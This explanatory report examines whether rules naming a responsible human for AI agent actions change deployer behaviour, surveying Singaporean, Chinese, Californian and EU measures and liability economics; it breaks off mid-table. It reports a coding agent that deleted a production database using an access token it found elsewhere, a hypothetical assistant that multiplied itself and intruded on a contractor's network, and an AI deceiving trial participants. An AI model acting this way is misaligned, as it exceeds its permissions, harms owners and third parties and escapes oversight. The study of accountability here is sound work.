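# Does tying every AI agent action to a responsible human change how deployers behave?

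## What the rules ask for and what they are meant to change

Human accountability for AI agents is the principle that some person or organisation must answer for what an AI agent does. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone else has set. Since 2024, regulators in Singapore and China, lawmakers in California and the European Union, and some legal scholars have put forward versions of the principle. Some versions call for organisations to record which agent did what, some determine who pays when an agent causes harm, and the strictest would make every action traceable to an identifiable human.

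Supporters expect such rules to make organisations more careful with the agents they run, while sceptics expect organisations to carry on as before and simply name the responsible person when something goes wrong. The rules are too new to have produced much evidence, but older schemes that attach names to risky activities, for example on company registers and bank accounts, provide some relevant evidence.

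### An agent with access to a customer database

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. It describes an agent by its action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal. A chatbot that can only draft a refund letter has a smaller action-space than an agent that can also send the letter and move the money.

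Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to maintain its customer database. The agent reads incoming emails, corrects addresses, merges duplicate records and deletes the accounts of customers who ask to leave. It has write access, which means it can change the data as well as read it. The retailer is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gains from what it does. The retailer relies on one company that trained the model, another that sells the agent software and a third that hosts the database.

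The retailer's records list the customer-service manager as responsible for the agent. The manager is therefore the named human, the person recorded as answerable for an agent's actions, whether or not that person controls them. This manager has little control. An engineer in another department chose the agent's permissions, the finance director set the testing budget, and the manager has to ask the engineers to switch the agent off. One night the agent mistakes customers with the same surname and postcode for duplicates and merges several thousand records. Furniture goes to the wrong houses and some customers lose money.

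A real company, the car-rental platform PocketOS, had a worse failure in April 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS lost its production database and backups, and Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later. Crane was both the deployer and the obvious human to name, because the company was his and he bore much of the loss. At the furniture retailer, the deployer and the human to name are different people, and most of the disagreement about naming a human concerns deployers of that kind.

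### Singapore's guidance

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It recommends that organisations give every agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". They should record the capacity in which the agent acts, for instance on its own or on behalf of a particular user, and issue and track all identities from one central system. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves.

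The recommendation allows an agent's identity to be tied to a human, a supervising agent or a department, and only the first option names a person. A supervising agent is itself software, so anyone looking for the responsible person has to trace at least one more link. A department has a head, but departments reorganise, and several people in one may have changed the agent's settings. The furniture retailer could meet the recommendation by writing "customer service" in the register.

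IMDA's advice on accountability goes further than its advice on identity. It says that deploying organisations and the humans who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and that organisations should divide the duties among leaders, product teams, security staff and users. Irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data, should require human approval. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well.

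IMDA includes a case from the accounting firm PwC Singapore that shows how the duties can be divided in practice. For a set of agents that draft sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and adequate human oversight, although a separate team selects the model, writes the prompts and builds the guardrails. The staff who use the drafts check them. IMDA words all of its recommendations as practices for organisations to consider, and ignoring them breaks no law.

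### China's two tracks

In China, one set of documents deals with the identity of agents and another with who pays for harm. The first set began with the *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents, which the Cyberspace Administration and two other state bodies issued on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a full English translation. Item 6 separates decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that the agent may take alone, and always gives the user the final say. Item 7 proposes to "explore" using blockchain and similar technology to keep traceable records of agent behaviour in key applications. Item 4 also proposes exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information on their developers, deployment methods and certifications. The listed information does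 not include a human responsible for the agent.

This document is better read as a plan for binding rules than as a binding rule itself. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses the term "implementation guidelines", and the wording of the text supports that reading. Most of the document's items instruct state bodies to study, explore or improve something, and the chapter on security and governance sets no fine for deployers. Geopolitechs expects strict filing, testing and recall duties for agents in finance, medicine and government. Item 11 points in that direction, but it leaves regulators to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and to act under other laws.

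A technical standard followed on 26 June. According to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), the State Administration for Market Regulation released seven sub-standards, whose topics include identity codes for agents and a single framework for managing them. China's national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and Cao does not say which kind this is.

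The second track has a more immediate effect. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion telling lower courts how to decide disputes over AI (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under Article 3, a defendant is liable only if the court finds fault, unless a statute imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. To decide whether there was fault, judges weigh how autonomous and transparent the system was, which precautions developers and providers took and could have taken, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

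The court went further in copyright cases. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) quotes a judge who explained that defendants cannot escape liability by pointing out that an AI produced the material, and that each party's liability should match its capacity to control and its duty of care. On that principle, the furniture retailer's manager, who could not change the agent's permissions, would be a poor candidate for liability.

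### California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It leaves every other defence in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and whether someone else was partly or wholly at fault. If a customer sues the furniture retailer, the customer still has to prove the case, but the retailer cannot plead that the agent merged the records of its own accord. The retailer can argue that the merger did not cause this customer's loss, that no sensible company would have foreseen it, or that the software vendor deserves most of the blame.

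The law bars the autonomy defence, but California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, contains no example of a defendant who had won with it and only one of a defendant who had tried something close to it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Two business groups opposed the Californian bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The enacted text addresses that concern with the clause on other defences, which the earlier draft lacked. With that clause in place, a deployer's expected legal bill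 has probably changed little, though the deployer can no longer hope to avoid it by using the autonomy defence.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive could shift more money. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, it counts software as a product, and member states must write it into national law. People can claim from the manufacturer, without showing that it was careless, if a defective product injures them or damages their private property or private data. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer or an authorised representative is liable instead, so that victims have someone in the Union to claim from. The directive matters less for deployers. The furniture retailer would count as a manufacturer only in special cases, for instance if it substantially modified the agent outside the original maker's control. Its customers could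 not use the directive to recover purely financial losses, and the retailer could not use it to recover the cost of its own ruined records.

None of these texts requires a deployer to name one human for each agent action. That demand comes mostly from management writing and scholarship. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes guidance for managers under which a named human should be accountable before an autonomous system makes any consequential decision.

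In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said the phrase "autonomous decision maker" permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The vote suggests that these experts do not want responsibility to rest with software, but it does not settle which human should be responsible. SmarterArticles raises the concern that a single named owner will turn out to be the nearest employee, who neither designed the system nor had much power to stop it.

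### Thin identification

The most precise scholarly version of the demand is in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defines thin identification as tying every action an AI takes to some human principal, the person for whom the AI acts. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheap open-source agents. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the agent that approved the connection.

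A court cannot consider whether a person was careless until someone has linked the act to that person. Arbel and colleagues therefore treat identification as a first step, after which the law may or may not hold anybody liable. They compare it with know-your-customer rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are so that investigators can trace a suspicious transfer to a person. Similarly, a regulator that wanted only licensed providers to run medical agents would need some way to tell who was running each agent.

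Arbel and colleagues also expect resistance. Anyone who runs agents risks liability and so will prefer, other things being equal, that the agents be hard to trace, and starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which could be traced to the owners. The owners could then be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues do not think that holding humans to account will be enough, and they want the law to apply to AI agents directly as well.

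### Tracing, explaining and paying

Discussions of accountability tend to conflate three demands. The first is traceability, the ability to follow an action back to a person or organisation, whether or not anyone then faces consequences. The furniture retailer has it if a log shows which agent merged the records, when, and with what permissions. The second is a duty to explain, which would require the retailer to say why the agent had write access, who tested it, and why nobody noticed the merge for hours. The third is that someone must bear the consequences, which are usually damages or a fine for a company and may be a lost job for an employee.

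| | Tracing | Explaining | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Each agent's identity leads to another agent, a user or a department | Approvers may have to justify high-risk decisions in writing | Left to contracts and general law |
| China's *Implementation Opinions* | Registration and traceable records, both still to explore | Users keep a right to know | No liability rule for deployers |
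| Chinese Supreme People's Court | No identity scheme | AI developers who deny copyright infringement must show how they trained the model | Whoever is at fault |
| California's AB 316 | None | None | Removes one defence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Someone within the Union must be reachable | Courts can order disclosure of evidence | Manufacturers, without proof of carelessness |
| Thin identification | Every action leads to a human | None | Left to other law |

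One of these demands can be met without another. If the law doesn't make the retailer liable, even a perfect log won't increase what it can expect to pay. And a customer who knows which shop ruined the order can sue the shop without learning the manager's name.

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the party that caused the harm took less care than the law required. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the party pays however careful it was. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm that its employees cause at work, even if the employer was not at fault. It exists partly because employees are often judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. If customers could sue only the retailer's manager, most would recover very little.

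### What a deployer can change

Two of the decisions a deployer faces under any of these rules are its activity level and its care level. The activity level is how many agents it runs and for which tasks. The care level is how much it spends on making each deployment safer, for instance through narrower permissions, better tests or backups that the agent cannot reach. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA also describes, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent handles the simplest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos therefore limits the agent's activity by excluding those requests, and exercises care by paying engineers and a reviewer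 to check its work on the rest.

Governments do not all want the same change. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) repeats the Chinese government's target of more than 70 per cent use of new-generation devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027. A rule that improved safety by making agents rare would defeat that policy.

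The retailer still has to decide whose name to put on the form. It might enter the director who approved the agent, the engineer who configured it, the manager who happens to work nearest to it, or somebody with no real connection to it. Company law and banking have terms for people in similar arrangements. The beneficial owner of a company is the human who actually owns or controls it, whoever's name is on the papers. A straw man lends their name to a company or account that someone else controls, and a money mule lends a bank account to move criminal money.

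A rule that requires only a name directly affects this decision but not the other two. It can make the retailer spend more on testing only if people expect harm to be traced to the named person and someone expects to suffer for it. Whoever expects to suffer must also be able to change the agent's permissions or budget, or to refuse the role until somebody else changes them.

### The two predictions

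The deterrence prediction is that these links hold, so a deployer who expects to bear the consequences of harm takes more care or keeps agents away from dangerous tasks before anything goes wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee used this reasoning when it argued that potential liability motivates organisations to invest in safety measures, testing and monitoring. Members of the Chinese court's adjudication committee reasoned similarly. They wanted to curb the profit motive of AI developers and providers to make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's own newspaper, 人民法院报. Both bodies had in mind companies that make or use AI, so the argument may not apply to an employee whom a company has named as responsible.

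The scapegoating prediction is that the deployer changes little besides the name on the form. If the agent causes harm, the named human takes the blame while the deployer keeps the gains. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for an automated system they had little control over. This can happen without anyone at the retailer planning it, if the form asks for a name, the manager's is the easiest to enter, and nobody gives the manager the power to switch the agent off.

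It would be evidence of deterrence if deployers took more care or used agents less after the rule took effect and before any accident. The furniture retailer, for example, might require approval before large mergers or remove the agent's permission to delete. Stronger evidence would be a fall in harm per deployment relative to similar firms not covered by the rule, with a larger fall where the named human controls the budget. It would be evidence of scapegoating if firms mostly named people without authority over the agent and those people were penalized, while permissions, spending and rates of harm stayed the same.

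Some seemingly decisive evidence would fit either prediction. A dismissal after an accident could reflect deterrence, which needs an occasional penalty to remain credible, or scapegoating, which also means penalizing someone. A drop in reported incidents may mean that agents do less damage or that named humans have learned not to report incidents. Longer forms and more signatures cost money, so they resemble care, but they help customers only if somebody who signs can also refuse approval. Both predictions can also come true within one firm, if a frightened manager checks the agent's work more closely while the directors, who feel safer with a name on file, give the agent more to do.

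## What theory predicts when the responsible party can be found and can pay

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled deterrence in accident law by treating a potential defendant as someone who compares the cost of preventing accidents with the cost of paying for them. In the basic model, the defendant has enough money to pay, cares only about average costs and spends nothing on lawyers. These are strong assumptions, but they isolate the effect of each liability rule.

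### How much care is worth paying for

Let x be what a deployer spends on care in a year, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm an accident does to other people. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell defines efficient care as the amount that minimises x + p(x)H, the deployer's spending plus the expected harm to others. More care lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Spending is therefore worthwhile until another dollar of care prevents only one dollar of expected harm.

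Suppose the furniture retailer's agent can cause only one kind of accident, a bad merge of customer records that costs other people $1,000,000. The retailer can choose no precautions, basic care or full care. Basic care means narrower permissions and a backup that the agent cannot reach. Full care adds an engineer who checks large merges before they go through.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
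|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Basic | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Full | $45,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $55,000 |

Full care is best by a small margin. The first $20,000 prevents $60,000 of expected harm, and the next $25,000 prevents another $30,000. An accident still happens one year in a hundred, which is acceptable in the model because no further available precaution is worth its price. If nobody could make the retailer pay for harm, it would spend nothing on precautions and leave other people with the expected loss of $100,000.

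### Why both rules produce full care

Under strict liability, the retailer pays $1,000,000 whenever the accident happens. Its expected costs are then the ones in the last column of the table, so it chooses full care, which has the lowest expected cost, $55,000.

A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court knows these figures and sets full care as the standard of due care. A retailer that meets the standard spends $45,000 on precautions and owes nothing for accidents. If it takes only basic care, it saves $25,000 on precautions but becomes liable for any accident, which brings its expected total cost to $60,000. With no care, its expected cost is $100,000. It gains nothing by exceeding the standard, because it already owes nothing for accidents.

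The general proof, which Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown, has the same structure. Efficient care, x*, is the amount that minimises x + p(x)H. Under negligence, anyone who takes less care than x* faces a cost of x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H and therefore more than x*, the cost of complying.

### Whether to run the agent at all

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much people do an activity, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) with the example of driving. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing to an injured pedestrian, so the driver has no reason to count the accidents that extra miles will cause and may go out on a whim. Under strict liability, the same driver goes out only when the trip is worth more than the expected payments to pedestrians.

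Suppose a deployment is worth $50,000 a year to the retailer before it pays for care. Under negligence, the retailer spends $45,000 on full care and goes ahead because it keeps $5,000. But other people still face $10,000 of expected harm, so the deployment's total cost is $55,000, more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to pay for that harm too and would lose $5,000 a year, so it leaves the work to its clerks.

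Suppose a deployer has many possible uses for agents. Let z be the number of deployments and b(z) their total benefit. Under strict liability the deployer maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)H) and stops adding deployments when the next one is worth less than $55,000. Under negligence it maximises b(z) − zx* and stops when the next one is worth less than $45,000. Deployments worth between $45,000 and $55,000 therefore go ahead under negligence, even though they cost more than they are worth once expected harm is included.

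This difference probably matters more for agents than for cars, because starting another copy of an agent costs so little. A company that ran a hundred such agents, taking full care with each, could expect an average of one accident a year, causing a million dollars in harm. Under a negligence rule, it would pay for none of these accidents. A court could in principle decide that running the hundredth agent was itself careless, but it would have to work out what that agent was worth, and courts seldom attempt this. Shavell shows that courts can compensate a little by requiring somewhat more than efficient care, since expensive precautions also make an activity less attractive.

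The argument applies most directly when the victims are strangers, but the retailer's victims are mostly its customers, who can shop elsewhere. If they knew exactly how risky each shop's agent was, the choice of liability rule would not matter. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know only the average risk of food poisoning cannot reward a kitchen that takes precautions, so without liability no kitchen has a reason to take them. Furniture buyers know even less about a shop's agents, so their choices are unlikely to replace liability.

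### The chance that the deployer has to pay

Everything so far assumes that someone always connects the harm to the retailer. Let q be the probability that someone does and the retailer has to pay. Under strict liability, the retailer now minimises x + qp(x)H, which gives the following expected costs.

| Care | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
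| Basic | $28,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 |
| Full | $47,000 | $50,000 | $54,000 |

At q = 0.2 the retailer takes no care, at 0.5 it takes basic care, and at 0.9 it takes full care. It switches from no care to basic care at q = 1/3 and from basic to full care at q = 5/6.

These figures are the strongest theoretical case for traceability. A rule that raised q from 0.2 to 0.9 would cut the risk of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, without a regulator having to specify any precautions. It would reduce the total cost of each deployment by $45,000 a year, so a system of agent identities and logs would be worth having at any price below that. The deployer would also drop some uses of agents. At q = 0.2, the retailer goes ahead with a deployment worth $50,000 and takes no precautions, because it bears only $20,000 of the $100,000 total cost. At q = 0.9, the retailer abandons the plan because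 it would cost it $54,000.

Small improvements in tracing may achieve nothing when precautions come in large steps. A rise in q from 0.1 to 0.3 would leave the retailer's care at zero. If the retailer could vary its care smoothly, it would take a little more care with every increase in q, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also compare how the two rules work when defendants often escape liability. In the simplest version of negligence, full care still costs the retailer $45,000 but frees it from all liability, whereas a careless retailer risks paying the whole $1,000,000. Full care is then the cheapest choice at any q above 0.625, so negligence needs less reliable tracing than strict liability. This advantage disappears if courts excuse a careless defendant for accidents that would have happened even with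 due care. Full care still leaves one of the ten percentage points of risk, so a retailer that took no precautions would have to pay for only the other nine. The threshold for full care then returns to five sixths.

A court can also make up for a low q by raising damages to H divided by q, a formula given in Shavell (2008), a later survey also called *Liability for Accidents*. At q = 0.2, the retailer would owe $5,000,000 for a $1,000,000 accident and would take full care again. But few courts award five times the harm, and many deployers could not pay it.

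The same arithmetic applies to contracts in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models firms that sell human oversight of AI and promise to pay the client if the oversight fails. To compensate the client on average, the promised sum must be at least the value at stake divided by the chance of proving the failure. But courts may refuse to enforce a promise far above the actual loss. In the model, courts in the United States and Austria enforce no more than the loss itself, so such promises are fully effective only if failures can almost always be proved. English courts might allow more, though Bauer knows of none that has yet done so to protect human oversight. The arithmetic is a reason to improve tracing rather than raise damages. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the arithmetic follows from Shavell's formula without any of the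 model's other assumptions.

How far an identity scheme would raise q depends on why q is low. Before a deployer pays, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an agent, connect the agent to the deployer, prove causation and decide the claim is worth bringing. An identity scheme mainly helps connect the agent to the deployer. The retailer's customers already know which shop lost their furniture, but may not sue because each has lost too little. In Arbel and colleagues' story about disposable open-source agents, however, investigators can't connect the agent to its deployer.

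Suppose investigators identify the deployer in a quarter of cases and four fifths of those cases end in payment, so q is 0.2. Identifying the deployer in every case would raise q to 0.8. The retailer would then take full care under the simplest form of negligence, but only basic care under strict liability.

Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical case for tracing in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, through human officeholders it could locate, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such person behind them. A log that names only the customer-service manager would supply one, but it might not change the retailer's q.

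### What a court can see

Under strict liability, a court has to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also calculate the efficient level of care and find out how much care the deployer took. Both are hard to do in cases involving AI agents. Courts have decades of experience with wet floors and faulty brakes, but almost none with how often narrower permissions prevent an agent from merging bad code.

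If a court wrongly accepts basic care as sufficient, the retailer spends only $20,000 on care and the risk stays at 4 per cent. The retailer will then run any deployment worth more than $20,000, although each one costs $60,000 once expected accident losses are included. If a court instead demands extra checks that bring the cost of care to $52,000 and reduce the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the retailer complies, because falling short would cost it at least $55,000. The total cost rises to $61,000, which is more than under basic care. If the required checks cost more than $55,000, the retailer would ignore the standard, take full care and pay for any accident, just as it would under strict liability.

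Courts also see only the precautions that leave a record. An engineer who reads every proposed merge and one who clicks "approve" without looking produce the same log. A court can therefore enforce the approval step and the signature, but not whether the engineer pays attention, so a negligence rule gives the retailer no legal reason to pay for that attention. Shavell illustrates the general point with a driver's glances at the rear-view mirror. Strict liability does encourage precautions that leave no record, because the retailer pays for accidents caused by inattention even if no one can prove the inattention.

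Human oversight of AI depends heavily on this kind of care. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output. Regulators and clients can easily verify that a firm named someone, but, as Bauer points out, they can observe nothing beyond that appointment and the training the firm provided.

Better logs would narrow the gap, and *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using logs, risk assessments and the design of safeguards as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. But logs can also reveal warnings that a firm ignored, so a deployer that expects a negligence suit may prefer to keep fewer of them. That would undo some of the benefit of a traceability rule. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how people and agents interacted is truly unavailable,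 but argues that missing evidence should not be treated as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

Courts could apply *res ipsa loquitur*, an old doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and leaves the defendant to prove adequate care. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers the doctrine for AI. A deployer without logs would struggle to prove adequate care and would be close to strictly liable. This gives deployers a reason to keep good logs, which they could use to defend themselves.

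### When several firms share the risk

The retailer is only one of the firms that could have prevented the bad merge. The model developer might have trained a more cautious model, and the software vendor might have required approval for large changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to such chains of firms and concludes that a rule that exempts any one of them encourages that firm to spend too little on prevention.

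Dividing damages between firms creates a different problem. If the retailer and the vendor each always paid half, the retailer would behave as it does at q = 0.5 and take only basic care. Dividing damages by fault avoids this, provided that careful firms pay nothing and the only careless firm pays everything. Colorado adopted a division between developers and deployers by relative fault in 2026 for some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The drawback is that courts have to decide what due care means for each firm in the chain.

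Two formal models from 2026 examine incentives in AI markets directly. In one, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, competing firms choose how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. The result depends on what the paper calls the "priced liability wedge", the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits. The wedge plays much the same role as q in the accident model. Firms deploy more agents than they can check when the wedge is small, and they spend more on verification as it grows. Lawsuits, insurance requirements and damage to a firm's reputation can all enlarge it.

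In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The firms bear the cost of safety accidents, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it has to bargain over access fees and does not collect the full value of a safer model. Making the provider liable leads to a similar outcome.

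Tsoy's result is encouraging about deployers, but it assumes that they already suffer losses from their accidents. If nobody can connect an accident to the deployer that caused it, that deployer won't lose reputation or face a regulator's penalty, and competition will push it less towards safety. The model also covers only everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

### The argument over which rule suits AI

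In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for strict liability. Weil focuses mainly on the developers of the most capable models, but the argument extends to deployers. These firms create risks that fall on other people, and strict liability would make them count those risks as costs. It would also spare courts from having to define reasonable care in a highly technical field.

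Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it rewards firms for developing new precautions. Negligence requires a firm to adopt established safety practices, and a firm that has adopted them gains nothing by looking for better ones. Suppose the retailer's engineers could develop a $5,000 test that cut the remaining risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would prevent $8,000 of expected harm. A strictly liable retailer would pay for the test. Under negligence, a retailer that already takes full care owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it would not spend the $5,000. This difference may matter more than the activity level for a technology whose safety methods are still changing quickly.

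Weil would add punitive damages to cover harms too large for any firm to pay. Suppose an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive a further $20 million, so that the firms pay for the catastrophe they risked while they still can. This punitive award would be 200 times the harm the victims suffered. Weil acknowledges that American courts resist high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages at all.

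The figure of 0.2 per cent is also very hard to establish. At 0.02 per cent the punitive award would fall to $200 million, and a jury probably could not tell the two risks apart. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and have to make them before anyone has seen the system fail. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also agreed that firms might eliminate the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. None of this affects the furniture retailer much, because its worst accident costs $1,000,000 and ordinary damages cover that.

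Critics of strict liability fear that it will stop useful deployments along with harmful ones. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying, raised this objection. It holds in the model if other people share in the benefits of a deployment. Suppose the deployment worth $50,000 to the retailer is worth another $8,000 to other firms, which learn from the retailer's experience. It should then go ahead, since its total value of $58,000 exceeds its total cost of $55,000, and it does under negligence but not under strict liability.

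Weil would subsidise the benefit and still charge the firm for the harm. An $8,000 subsidy would solve the problem if a government could tell which deployments to subsidise. The objection seems stronger for firms that develop new methods than for a shop that uses a standard agent to correct addresses, because most of the shop's benefits go to the shop or to customers who pay for them.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules depend on intent, and that AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. A deployer might therefore escape liability by letting an agent do what an employee could not lawfully do on purpose. They would hold the people and organisations behind the agent to objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of intent. The standard may be negligence, strict liability or the especially high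 duty of a trustee, depending on what the law would require if a human did the work. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead allow courts to treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes.

For defamation, Ayres and Balkin favour negligence because it is flexible and less likely to discourage useful innovation. They also want the law to regulate the choice of whether to use AI at all, but negligence as courts usually apply it has little influence on whether people engage in an activity.

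Their most useful principle for deployers is that replacing a human with an agent should not reduce the care anyone owes. Vicarious liability already makes the retailer pay for a clerk's careless merge, so equal treatment would make it pay whenever its agent did something that would count as careless in a clerk. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) likewise suggests combining negligence with vicarious liability as agents become more autonomous. Suppose that even a careful clerk would have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the accident. After taking full care, the retailer would then be liable for only half of the remaining 1 per cent risk. Its expected cost would be $50,000, midway between the costs under negligence and strict liability.

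This compromise requires a standard for judging the agent's conduct. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AIs that do the same task. That standard would tighten as agents improved. It would also free the deployer of any better-than-average agent from liability, so the deployer would again have no reason to consider the remaining accidents when deciding how many agents to run.

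Over-deterrence has a precedent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by the 1980s uncertainty about American liability law had made insurance unaffordable or unobtainable for vaccine manufacturers, day-care providers and many others. Strict liability would remove the uncertainty about due care but not about how much a court will award. The paper also notes that very few cases reach trial, so courts would be slow to establish what due care means for agents, which weakens the case for negligence as well.

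High standards can also change who builds agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a rule that would hold specialised agents, such as medical ones, to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. Large developers with money to lose might stop making specialised agents, and smaller companies with fewer resources might then supply less reliable ones.

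## What theory predicts when the named human cannot pay or lacks control

In the accident model so far, the furniture retailer pays for the harm its agent causes. A rule that requires a named human may instead make an employee liable, such as the customer-service manager. Economists have studied the choice between employer and employee liability since the early 1980s, and in the simplest case it makes no difference.

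### When it does not matter who is liable

Suppose victims can sue only the manager, under strict liability, and the manager is rich enough to pay $1,000,000. On average, the manager would lose $100,000 a year if the retailer takes no care, $40,000 if it takes basic care and $10,000 if it takes full care. Anyone who takes the job will want that much extra salary, so the retailer has to pay it. Including precautions, the retailer's total cost is $100,000 with no care, $60,000 with basic care and $55,000 with full care. It faced the same totals when it was liable itself, so it again chooses full care.

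Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, explains that the result is general because an employer and an employee can agree on who will bear a loss, regardless of whom the law holds liable. If the law makes the employee pay but the employer can bear the risk more easily, the employer can promise to reimburse the employee, and a contract can likewise shift the cost from the employer to the employee. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, calls this the equivalence principle and traces it to work on penalties by Newman and Wright (1990) and by Segerson and Tietenberg (1992). On this view, a regulator can impose the penalty on either party as long as the total is right.

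Sykes gives two conditions for the result. Victims must collect the same sum whoever is liable, and the employer and employee must be able to negotiate and enforce their bargain cheaply. Sykes thinks both conditions often fail in practice. In the furniture example, the manager must also know how carefully the retailer runs the agent, since otherwise the salary cannot reflect it.

### A manager with $100,000

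If the manager has only $100,000 in assets, a $1,000,000 award costs them no more than a $100,000 award, because there is nothing more to take. The manager therefore asks for much less extra pay.

| Care | Cost of care | Manager's expected loss | Retailer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Basic | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
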